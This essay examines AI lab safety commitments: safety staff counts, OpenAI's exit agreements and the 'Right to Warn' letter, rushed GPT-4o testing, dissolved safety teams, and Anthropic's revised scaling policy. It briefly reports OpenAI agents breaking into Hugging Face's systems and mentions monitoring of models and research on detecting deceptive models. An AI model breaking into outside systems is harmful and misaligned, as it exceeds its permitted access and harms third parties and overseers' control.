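|---|---|---|
| AGI safety: aligning and controlling future systems | 30 | 16 |
| Preparedness: testing models for severe risks | 10 | 15 |
| Content safety: stopping harmful answers from current products | 50 | 75 |
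| Security: protecting models from theft | 20 | 30 |
| All four groups | 110 | 136 |

Kokotajlo's group shrinks by nearly half. If preparedness staff are included, the count falls from 40 to 31. If content safety staff are also included, it rises from 90 to 106, and all four groups together grow by 24%. A critic could use these counts to write that OpenAI was losing its safety researchers in the same week that a spokesperson used them to announce record investment in safety staff.

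The narrow count suits Kokotajlo's argument that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, because a moderator who stops ChatGPT from writing racist jokes does little to prepare the company for AGI. But the count would be too narrow for Leike's complaint, since his list of neglected work included both security and preparedness. He would have had reason to welcome the 15 extra people in those groups, even if he thought they could not replace the 14 who had left.

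The size of the company matters too. If the invented company had grown from 1,000 employees to 1,700 over the same period, its four safety groups would have fallen from 11% of the workforce to 8%. Its leaders could say that it had more safety staff, while a critic could say that safety was getting a smaller share of the company's effort.

The end of the Superalignment team made it harder to count safety staff. Its researchers now belonged to OpenAI's "broader research arm", as Holmes put it in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Someone there might both improve a product and study how to supervise it, and the company could fairly count them as a whole safety researcher, as half of one or not at all.

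People who doubt the danger may not care which count is right. Goldman noted that Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, both prominent AI researchers, share LeCun's view that the threat to humanity is overhyped. These critics say AGI is decades away, and they would not be very concerned about having 14 fewer people working on it.

### Google DeepMind's figures

In August 2024, Google DeepMind's main team for technical work on existential risk wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Together, those increases would have made the team about 90% larger in under two years, whereas Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's equivalent staff had fallen by almost half.

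The post did not give the team's size, so a reader asked for it in the comments. One of its authors answered that anything between 30 and 50 people was "defensible", depending on where one drew the boundaries. He had calculated the growth using one specific but arbitrary boundary, and expected other boundaries to give similar results. He added that the count left out people who worked on present-day safety or on making models robust against attack.

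At those growth rates, a team of 30 would have started 2023 with about 16 people, and a team of 50 with about 26. That difference is as large as some of the changes disputed at OpenAI. But the author told readers who was excluded and how uncertain the total was, while OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman neither.

The comparison with OpenAI has limits. Google DeepMind's team reported its own growth figures, in a post meant to show other researchers what it had achieved, and no outsider checked them. Kokotajlo was by then an outside critic with his own reasons to see decline. Google DeepMind also did not publish how much compute the team received, so readers can't tell whether the new staff had enough, a question that OpenAI's experience suggests is worth asking.

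In the same team's next major update, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) gave no headcount. They wrote that work on severe risks from Google's most advanced models was now "spread across a huge number of teams". Their own group used to avoid safety problems that were current priorities for Gemini, Google's main AI model. It now worked on some of them because it expected the lessons to carry over to more powerful systems. These changes make the old category of AGI safety staff harder to count, though they may well be a better way to do the research.

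### What would make a resource claim checkable

An AI company could write a pledge that outsiders could check. It might promise projects on a published list 20 million hours on chips of a stated grade by a certain date, with at least 4 million hours each year. A fixed number of hours would end any argument about what the percentage refers to, and the yearly minimum would stop the company from leaving almost everything until the end. The list would keep ordinary product work out of the total, and the chip grade would rule out meeting the promise with low-grade hardware.

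An independent auditor would have to compare the company's promise with its allocation records. Companies can reasonably object that compute totals can reveal to competitors how large a model they are training. But the auditor could see the records in confidence and publish only whether the company had met its target. The auditor should also look at refused requests, because a team that keeps asking for more compute is probably short of it, even if it has received everything the company promised.

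To support a claim about safety staffing, the company would also have to say which jobs it counted, use the same definition every year and give its total number of employees. It should count people who split their time as fractions and report transfers separately from hires, since moving ten engineers into a safety group is different from recruiting ten specialists. Even a perfect count would not show whether the staff were good at their jobs or whether managers listened to them.

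Recent claims are still hard to compare with the 2023 pledge. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. roon likened the figure to the 2023 pledge, joking "superalignment achieved" in a post that the newsletter thezvi reproduced.

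The two percentages have little in common. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) points out that OpenAI's estimate is 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models, not 20% of all the inference inside the company. If a company with 900 units of compute uses 50 to run the models it monitors, monitoring takes another 10 units, or about 1% of its compute. That is still a significant amount, and Heath called it "a substantial compute tax". But it is used to monitor models, while the compute pledged in 2023 was for research on how to align superintelligence.

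Altman also told Heath that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. He gave no figure. The circumstances make the statement believable, but outsiders are no better able to check such a claim than they were in 2024.

None of the three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, appears to have published independently audited figures for safety compute or safety staff since these disputes began. OpenAI could still do so for its 2023 pledge, whose four-year period has not ended. An auditor with access to the allocation records could report how much compute has gone to aligning superintelligence and how much to other work that OpenAI now calls safety.

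## June and July 2024: OpenAI's safety record, the staff letter and who was free to speak

Without an audit, the public depends on OpenAI's current and former employees to learn how much compute or testing time its safety teams get. Most employees who left before late May 2024 had signed a promise never to criticise the company.

### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike published his criticisms, Vox revealed that OpenAI was giving departing employees a contract that barred them for life from disparaging the company and from telling anyone that the contract existed. Those who refused to sign within 60 days could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Equity often made up most of an employee's pay and could be worth millions of dollars.

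In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one former employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Another declined to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares but told him it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares.

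Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to. Four days later, Vox published documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI this power and carried Altman's signature. The signature doesn't prove that he lied, because he could have signed without reading every clause. But Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier, so some people at OpenAI knew of the problem before Vox published. Altman's statement also didn't cover the tender offers. OpenAI could have excluded a critic from them, leaving him unable to sell his shares, and the statement would still have been true.

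On 23 May OpenAI went further, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It promised not to cancel vested equity, removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter, later wrote that Sutskever had a mutual agreement, so people should not read much into his silence about OpenAI's safety work.

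After OpenAI released Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, from his agreement not to criticise the company, he noticed that he still could not reveal that he had ever made it. He had to ask human resources for permission. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements, and counts five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone and that most had not posted about it.

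Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

### What the signatories asked for

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven came from OpenAI. Seven of these had left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, who had praised Leike as a colleague three weeks earlier. The other four still worked there and signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while working at a company the letter addressed.

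They argued that AI companies know far more than anyone else about the risks of their systems, have little obligation to share it and have money to lose if someone else oversees them. Employees could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They wanted AI companies to commit to four things:

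1. Companies would not use agreements to prohibit criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

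Most of this concerns the conditions under which staff could make charges about safety, and the letter itself contains few. Nanda said that he had nothing to warn about at either his current or his former employer. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found only one specific complaint in Kokotajlo's interview with the New York Times that day: that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer's writer, Casey Newton, acknowledged that confidentiality might explain why the charges felt so thin.

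An essay from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, urged the signatories to speak out first instead of asking for protection. That was a little unfair to Kokotajlo, because the confidentiality terms he accepted when he joined still bound him, even though he had refused to sign the exit agreement.

Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI hoping that it would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable. In a separate statement, he said it "never made this pivot". He also told the New York Times that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but little had changed.

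### OpenAI's defence from its record

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, answered the letter about whistleblowers by saying the company was proud of its record. In August, OpenAI repeated that statement almost word for word to Fortune in reply to a count of researchers. The statement was general enough to be used for both, and it didn't engage closely with either.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Techopedia that the company had a record of not releasing technology until it had created the necessary safeguards. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022 and spent more than six months aligning it before releasing it in 2023. It had developed Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice, in 2022 and had still not released it broadly. It was also holding back Sora, which makes video from written descriptions.

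These examples are better than most of what the company had offered in May, because they have dates and outsiders could see that the products were not on general sale. They show that OpenAI sometimes accepted a commercial cost to be cautious, though a company can also hold back a product for other reasons, such as the expense of running it. But the most obvious dangers of a voice imitator or a video generator are fraud and fake news, which people already understand and can recognise when they happen. Kokotajlo was worried about systems that might surpass people at everything, and a company could be careful with Voice Engine and still do too little research on how to control such systems.

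The spokesperson also argued that safety was good business, because 92% of the 500 largest American companies used OpenAI's tools and would not subscribe to unsafe ones. Those customers give OpenAI a strong reason to stop its chatbot from insulting people or leaking their data, but much less reason to study a model that nobody can buy yet.

In response to the signatories' requests, OpenAI could say that it had already dropped the non-disparagement clause. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline, open since April, and question-and-answer sessions with the board, which met part of the second request. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders argued that concerns should reach outside experts at the same time as the company, because leaders have an incentive to play down problems. The spokesperson said that former employees could be critical as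 long as they did not jeopardise the confidentiality of OpenAI's technology, which came close to meeting the third request. OpenAI did not offer to protect anyone who published confidential information.

### One week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post published a report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, that bore on this defence because it concerned a much more recent release. GPT-4o, launched on 13 May, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. The testers squeezed the tests into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

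Held replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been "stressful for our teams". She said the company had run extensive internal and external tests, had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future.

A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously but on the company's side, confirmed that the tests had taken one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed." "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" he said, adding that the team was rethinking its whole approach.

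He also said that in April he had warned Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other leaders that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. By his account, the team held dry runs in the weeks before it received the final model, and booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

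This fallback plan is the best part of OpenAI's defence. Testers who find a problem a few days before a launch are under great pressure to explain it away if the only remedy is to cancel it. OpenAI's testers could have asked to launch the older model instead. The plan also makes the launch party look less damning, because the company would have had something to launch either way.

But the plan worked only if someone recognised an alarming result in time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reads the test results and advises the leadership, was told in advance that it would have little time to analyse them. Hiring enough evaluators helps get the tests done in a week, but it doesn't help a few advisers interpret an ambiguous result faster. Staff had also arranged the safety work so that it would not need to delay GPT-4o's launch. Five days after the launch, Altman and Brockman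 wrote that it was fine for safety work on future systems to delay releases.

The six months spent on GPT-4 covered all the work of making it behave well, while the week spent on GPT-4o covered only the tests for catastrophic risks on the final version, so the two periods should not be compared. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, outside testers also checked it for problems including violent content, misinformation and bias. The employees who complained expected the model to pass, and nothing in the Post's account suggests that it was dangerous. They were dismayed because OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought the first time it mattered, even though the procedure was easiest to follow properly with a model that was expected to pass.

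Saunders, who had resigned in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before GPT-4o was tested, so his complaint must be about earlier products. Another signatory, Jacob Hilton, had written in June that the Preparedness Framework was thorough but that the teams applying it might have "little recourse" if given too little time. A month later, OpenAI employees told a newspaper that this had happened. They asked not to be named because they feared retaliation.

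### Joshua Achiam's objection

Some people who cared about AGI risk and still worked at OpenAI thought the letter was a mistake. Joshua Achiam, who later became the company's head of mission alignment, told the signatories so in posts that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted at length in *OpenAI #8*. He agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form, but he objected to the request on confidential information, which he thought would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. Some of what AI companies keep secret would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

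Achiam also argued that safety researchers who claimed the right to publish what they heard would stop being invited to meetings. "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings," he wrote. Researchers can influence a product only if they hear about it early enough, and they often do so because the people building it invite them to meetings. Those people can speak frankly as long as they trust everyone in the room to keep confidences. Without invitations, researchers would learn about problems only after the launch. Achiam thought the existing arrangement was a good one, because companies had let employees voice their worries about AGI for years, forbidding only the sharing of confidential information.

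Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that colleagues there brought her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns. They did so knowing she could delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that product teams will accept someone who may block them. It doesn't address Achiam's point about disclosure, since Askell objected inside the company and had not claimed a right to go to the press.

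Saunders's explanation of the letter deals with disclosure more directly, using the example of Eve, who works at a fictional company, AICorp. She reports a concern through the company's anonymous process, which promises an answer within 30 days, and hears nothing. She may then talk to a reporter, but should reveal as little confidential information as she can. If she had skipped the process and posted a rant containing trade secrets, the letter would not protect her. On this reading, a company can avoid almost all public disclosures by setting up a process that works.

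This is far from carte blanche. Achiam still had a point, because someone has to decide whether a process is adequate and whether it has failed, and the signatories did not say who. They wanted employees to remain free to go public if their company had no adequate process, which in practice leaves that decision to each employee. Zvi supported the first three requests and thought the fourth went too far, though not as far as Achiam claimed. A regulator that could receive confidential reports would solve much of the problem, because product staff should worry less about a concern going to an official bound to secrecy than about it going to a newspaper.

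Achiam's description of the existing bargain is harder to defend. Until the previous month, people leaving OpenAI had been signing away the right to criticise it, even using public information, so confidentiality was not the only red line for them. It was also not always clear what counted as confidential. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed for leaking, said the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. If his account is accurate, a careful employee could have broken the confidentiality rules without knowing.

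In October 2025 Achiam publicly criticised OpenAI for sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had opposed it. He revealed no secrets, but he wrote that he was speaking at "possibly a risk to my whole career", according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*.

### Shares, secrets and selection

Remaining staff have a financial reason to think well of their employer. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and Newton noted that the company's commercial prospects made their equity worth millions. This doesn't mean that they were insincere, but it is easier to believe that a company is careful when a public scandal about its carelessness would cost you a lot of money.

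Staff who stayed could also sell more of their equity. CNBC reported that in at least two tender offers, the limit was $10 million for current employees and $2 million for former employees. OpenAI had assured Vox that former employees could sell "at the same price" as others, which didn't rule out a lower limit on how much they could sell.

Removing the threat to equity did not free everyone to speak. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and founded METR, signed the exit agreement and later said fear of losing money had never affected what she did. She thought confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power silenced people more. A company can become less willing to collaborate on a critic's research, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. The fear of speaking returned after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026.

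Former employees have interests too. Some go to work for a competitor, as Leike did, and Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another signatory, have since joined Anthropic. Others build a new career on their warnings. Those who keep their OpenAI shares have a reason not to criticize the company, because a scandal would make them poorer. Kokotajlo was in this position once OpenAI confirmed that it would not cancel his shares.

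Who is in each group matters at least as much as anyone's motives, since dissatisfied staff are more likely to leave. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, and 30 of them think its preparation is inadequate. Half of these 30 resign, and five of the other 70 leave to have children or start companies.

| | People | Think preparation inadequate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 100 | 30 | 30% |
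| Those who leave | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Those who stay | 80 | 15 | 19% |

Even if everyone tells the truth, a journalist who interviews former staff will conclude that most safety researchers are alarmed, while one who interviews current staff will conclude that few are. If the 15 critics who stayed keep quiet in public, the company's current staff will look almost unanimous to outsiders, and its former staff will seem strongly opposed to it.

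Selection can't explain everything at OpenAI, because so many people left. Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of its roughly 30 AGI safety staff had gone by August 2024. Even if only half of them left because they had lost confidence in the company, that would be nearly a quarter of the specialists, not counting any who lost confidence but stayed. But people who take jobs in AGI safety are already more worried than most engineers, so their alarm is more informative if it grew while they worked at the company. Saunders told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself, which suggests he had been more confident in it earlier.

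### What a sacrifice can show

Peter Salib, a law professor, argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that the departures were themselves a warning. OpenAI was such a good place to do safety research, he reasoned, that people who believed AI was dangerous would leave only if the company had clearly stopped supporting their work. He rejected a less alarming explanation, that safety research had become unnecessary and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, because Leike and Sutskever were talented enough to move to equally prestigious jobs making AI more capable.

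The argument works better for some people than for others. Leike joined Anthropic, another advanced AI company, within two weeks and could study its models, so he gave up less influence than Salib supposed. Salib also counted Sutskever among the alarmed, although Sutskever said when he left that OpenAI would build safe AGI. And people who stay may be acting on the same belief about the danger as those who leave. If a job at OpenAI is the best place from which to make AI safer, Achiam's decision to keep his is some evidence that he thought the work could still succeed.

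Kokotajlo risked more. His equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and press estimates valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He kept it in the end, but when he refused to sign he had good reason to expect to lose it. People rarely risk that much money to say something they don't believe, so it is hard to dismiss him as an opportunist. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity had vested, has a similar claim to be taken seriously.

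Kokotajlo's sacrifice suggests that he was sincere, but not that he was right. He worked on governance and forecasting, so he was well placed to judge the company's plans but less well placed to say whether a particular test had been adequate. He also wrote in May 2024 that he had wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI but was "not sure what I'd want to say yet". He made the sacrifice before deciding what to say, so it isn't evidence for any particular charge he made later. The most useful witness on the testing of GPT-4o was the preparedness team member who was defending OpenAI. He had helped to run the tests, and he admitted that the schedule had been squeezed when denying it would have been easier.

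## October 2024 to February 2026: closed safety teams and changed pledges

Miles Brundage ended his six years at OpenAI as its senior adviser for AGI readiness. His job was to tell the company's executives and board where they fell short. When he announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving, he told the public where they fell short, too.

### What Brundage meant by "ready"

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab (a company building the most capable models) was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He defined readiness as "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". This standard rises as models become more capable, so a company that can safely run this year's models may be unready for next year's. Brundage disliked the term AGI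 partly because it suggests a single threshold.

He added that he did not think this was "a controversial statement among OpenAI's leadership". We have only his word for what the leaders thought, but he had been advising them on this subject. He also listed Altman among those who had commented on earlier drafts, as Meyer (2024) noted in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Altman therefore had a chance to object, unless the draft he read lacked that sentence.

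OpenAI's leaders could easily accept the statement that the company was not ready for AGI, because AGI did not exist yet and the company could still be ready when it arrived. Brundage treated that as a separate question and did not say whether OpenAI was on track. He wrote that this depended on how the company's safety and security culture developed, on regulation, and on how hard the technical problems turned out to be. Leike had gone further in May, saying he was worried that OpenAI was not on course to solve those problems.

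OpenAI's spokesperson did not dispute the assessment. The spokesperson said that independent research would let Brundage have a wider impact and that the company was "excited to learn from his work". OpenAI also offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence.

Brundage left on good terms, so the friendly reply was fitting. He said he lacked time for research he thought important, found OpenAI's limits on publishing too tight, wanted to be less biased, and had already given the executives and board much of his advice. He still recommended the company as a place to work. But he had advised OpenAI on readiness and had just said publicly that it wasn't ready, so its leaders had a strong reason to dispute this if they thought he was wrong.

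Meyer suggested a less high-minded reason for Brundage's departure, his shrinking role. OpenAI had hired senior policy staff above him and narrowed his job over the years, and he was about to lose his economics researchers to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Brundage did not immediately respond to Meyer's questions. Even if the reshuffle pushed him out, his assessment would be no less reliable, since nobody at the company contradicted it.

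### Where the work went

OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The economists moved to Chatterji's team, and the other staff joined various teams. Brundage was arranging to transfer some projects to Joshua Achiam, who had opposed the staff letter that June and was building a team called Mission Alignment.

That team lasted less than a year and a half. Altman had announced it on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati said she was leaving, to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist", to study how AI will change the world. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and said the former members were doing similar work, but did not disclose their new assignments.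 Achiam had left the company by August 2026.

A project that Brundage handed to Achiam in October 2024 would therefore have lost two teams and two leaders in under two years. It may still be going, because researchers can take projects with them to new jobs. But OpenAI has not published a list of what moved where, and at least some of the work seems to have been left without a team. One of Brundage's colleagues, who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities and on the governance of AI agents, left after the AGI Readiness team closed. In a farewell message to staff, this researcher said they could not see a place at OpenAI to continue the work.

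Other work had already spread beyond Brundage's group. His teams started OpenAI's use of outside red teams, which continued with GPT-4o. They also led the work on the company's first several system cards, the reports on a model's tests and risks published with its release.

### The case for spreading safety work

OpenAI had argued since it dissolved the Superalignment team that safety research works better inside the wider research organisation than in a separate team. There is a good case for this, because many safety problems start with a decision about how to train a model, and a separate team may hear of that decision only after the training run. A safety researcher who sits with the people doing the training can object before the run starts. Colleagues can also send warnings to a central team and then forget them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*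 (2026) points out that many security organisations have moved their specialists closer to the engineers for these reasons and called it an improvement.

This works only if the projects continue, particularly those with no immediate use in a product. For example, a company might close a team of ten researchers who study how to catch a model that is deceiving its developers, and move two of them to each of five product groups. If each researcher spends 60% of the week on the group's current product a year later, and the rest on deception research, the company still employs all ten safety researchers, but deception research gets the working time of four people.

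A named person also has to be responsible, so colleagues and outsiders know whom to ask when a project stops. Someone whose main duty is safety needs the authority to delay a release. Otherwise, a researcher who finds a problem may have to persuade the manager whose launch she would delay.

Public evidence on these three conditions is patchy. It includes a later dispute, from August 2026, about the Preparedness team that had tested GPT-4o.

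| | AGI Readiness, 2024 | Mission Alignment, 2026 | Preparedness, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the projects continue? | Economic research did; the rest is unclear | OpenAI said the staff did similar work | Work on biological and cyber risks did |
| Who became responsible? | Chatterji for economics, Achiam for some other projects | Nobody named | Saachi Jain, head of safety |
| Who could delay a release? | The team advised executives and the board; no veto is known | No veto is known | OpenAI has not said who decides |

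The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. TNW repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, and later added the company's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, explaining that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, specialists in separate areas take responsibility for the risks, but the accounts differ over whether those specialists still make up a team.

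OpenAI had not previously said which executive was in charge of this work, so outsiders learned something useful from the denial. But naming her helps only if she stays long enough to be held to account. Dylan Scandinaro had run Preparedness for about five months before he moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed other recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed for less than a year.

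Heidecke's role went to an executive in charge of both research and safety, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). This gives safety a place in research decisions, as advocates of dispersal recommend. It also makes one person answerable for both slow research and unsafe research, so that person must decide which to risk.

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that in early August, shortly after the reorganisation, it slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Somebody could still stop a model, but we don't know whether it was Jain, one of her research leaders or Altman. If a safety specialist made the decision and the company accepted it, the dispersal of the Preparedness team has passed a serious test. If Altman made it after his company's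 agents had attacked Hugging Face, it shows only that the chief executive can stop a model.

### Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research group, resigned in February 2026 and published his letter on X. He wrote that "the world is in peril," according to Scripps News. He also suggested that it had become difficult to ensure the organisation's principles really guided what it did.

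Only the remark about principles is a charge against Anthropic. The line about peril is alarming, but Anthropic's founders also thought advanced AI could be catastrophic. Sharma led research on safeguards, so he was well placed to make the charge, at least about that work. But it is hard to check without knowing of a particular decision in which Anthropic set a principle aside. Later that month, Anthropic made public a decision that outsiders could examine.

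### What Anthropic removed from its policy and what it added

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 as a set of conditional promises. If a model gained a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company would apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined the lower levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank, to fill in once it knew more. If it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, it would pause.

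Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. The comparison below draws on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Pause, with an exception if competitors are careless | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
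| Protecting models from theft by governments | Required at a higher level of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that can do AI research | Make a case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Pursue published safety goals once a model can fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific goals, which are not binding |
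| Reporting | Reports on particular models | The same, plus a Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the ASL-3 measures it had activated in May 2025. These include automatic filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. But it weakened its promises about models that did not exist yet, which are the models the departing staff worry about.

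Risk Reports are the most useful addition. In each one, Anthropic must judge the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify it. It has promised to admit when a model poses significant risks, even if competitors' models would put the world in about as much danger anyway. When that comparison plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

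Anthropic must also bring in an outside reviewer, but only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, receives a nearly complete copy and is asked to publish comments within 30 days. These reviews could settle many arguments about what happens inside the company. When the policy came out, Anthropic said that none of its models required such a review yet, but that it was running pilots.

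Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, which also concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This first promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

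Anthropic and four competitors might all have highly capable models, with only three of the four competitors able to make a strong argument that theirs are safe. Neither promise would then apply, because Anthropic would have no lead and one competitor would not be careful. A critic would say that this is when somebody most needs to stop. Anthropic's answer is that stopping alone would achieve very little.

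Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the same structure.

### Kaplan's defence: competitors will not wait

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer presented his remark alongside the longer argument in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic argued there that if a careful developer stops while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace. The careful developer also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged in the same passage that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

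This change concedes a good deal to the critics. Anthropic no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others do, and it argues that stopping could be worse than continuing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still defending the change in September 2026.

The old policy already allowed for careless competitors, which seriously weakens Kaplan's argument. Since its second version, a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. It could have kept the promise to pause and used this exception if needed. Williams and Freund add that a real pause by a leading company would have been a credible warning and might have pushed others to act, whereas a report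 admitting to high risk will not get the same reaction. Every competitor can also use Kaplan's reasoning, and no company will pause if they all do.

Williams and Freund nevertheless preferred the new policy, after a "rather negative" initial reaction. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They argued that a company relying on the exception would be tempted to claim that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. I put more weight on their point about honesty than on Kaplan's about competition, because a promise that nobody expects the company to keep gives the public false comfort.

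### Karnofsky's defence: the old promises were a mistake

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3, but he had not been at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he considers it an error to make specific commitments and prefers to set goals to aim for. One argument for the change was that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to pay for very expensive safeguards or even to pause. Karnofsky also stressed how much effort the ASL-3 measures had taken and said that the highest security standard was not currently possible.

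Anthropic (2026) described another problem when it announced the change. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This makes it hard to apply rules that depend on whether a model has crossed a set threshold.

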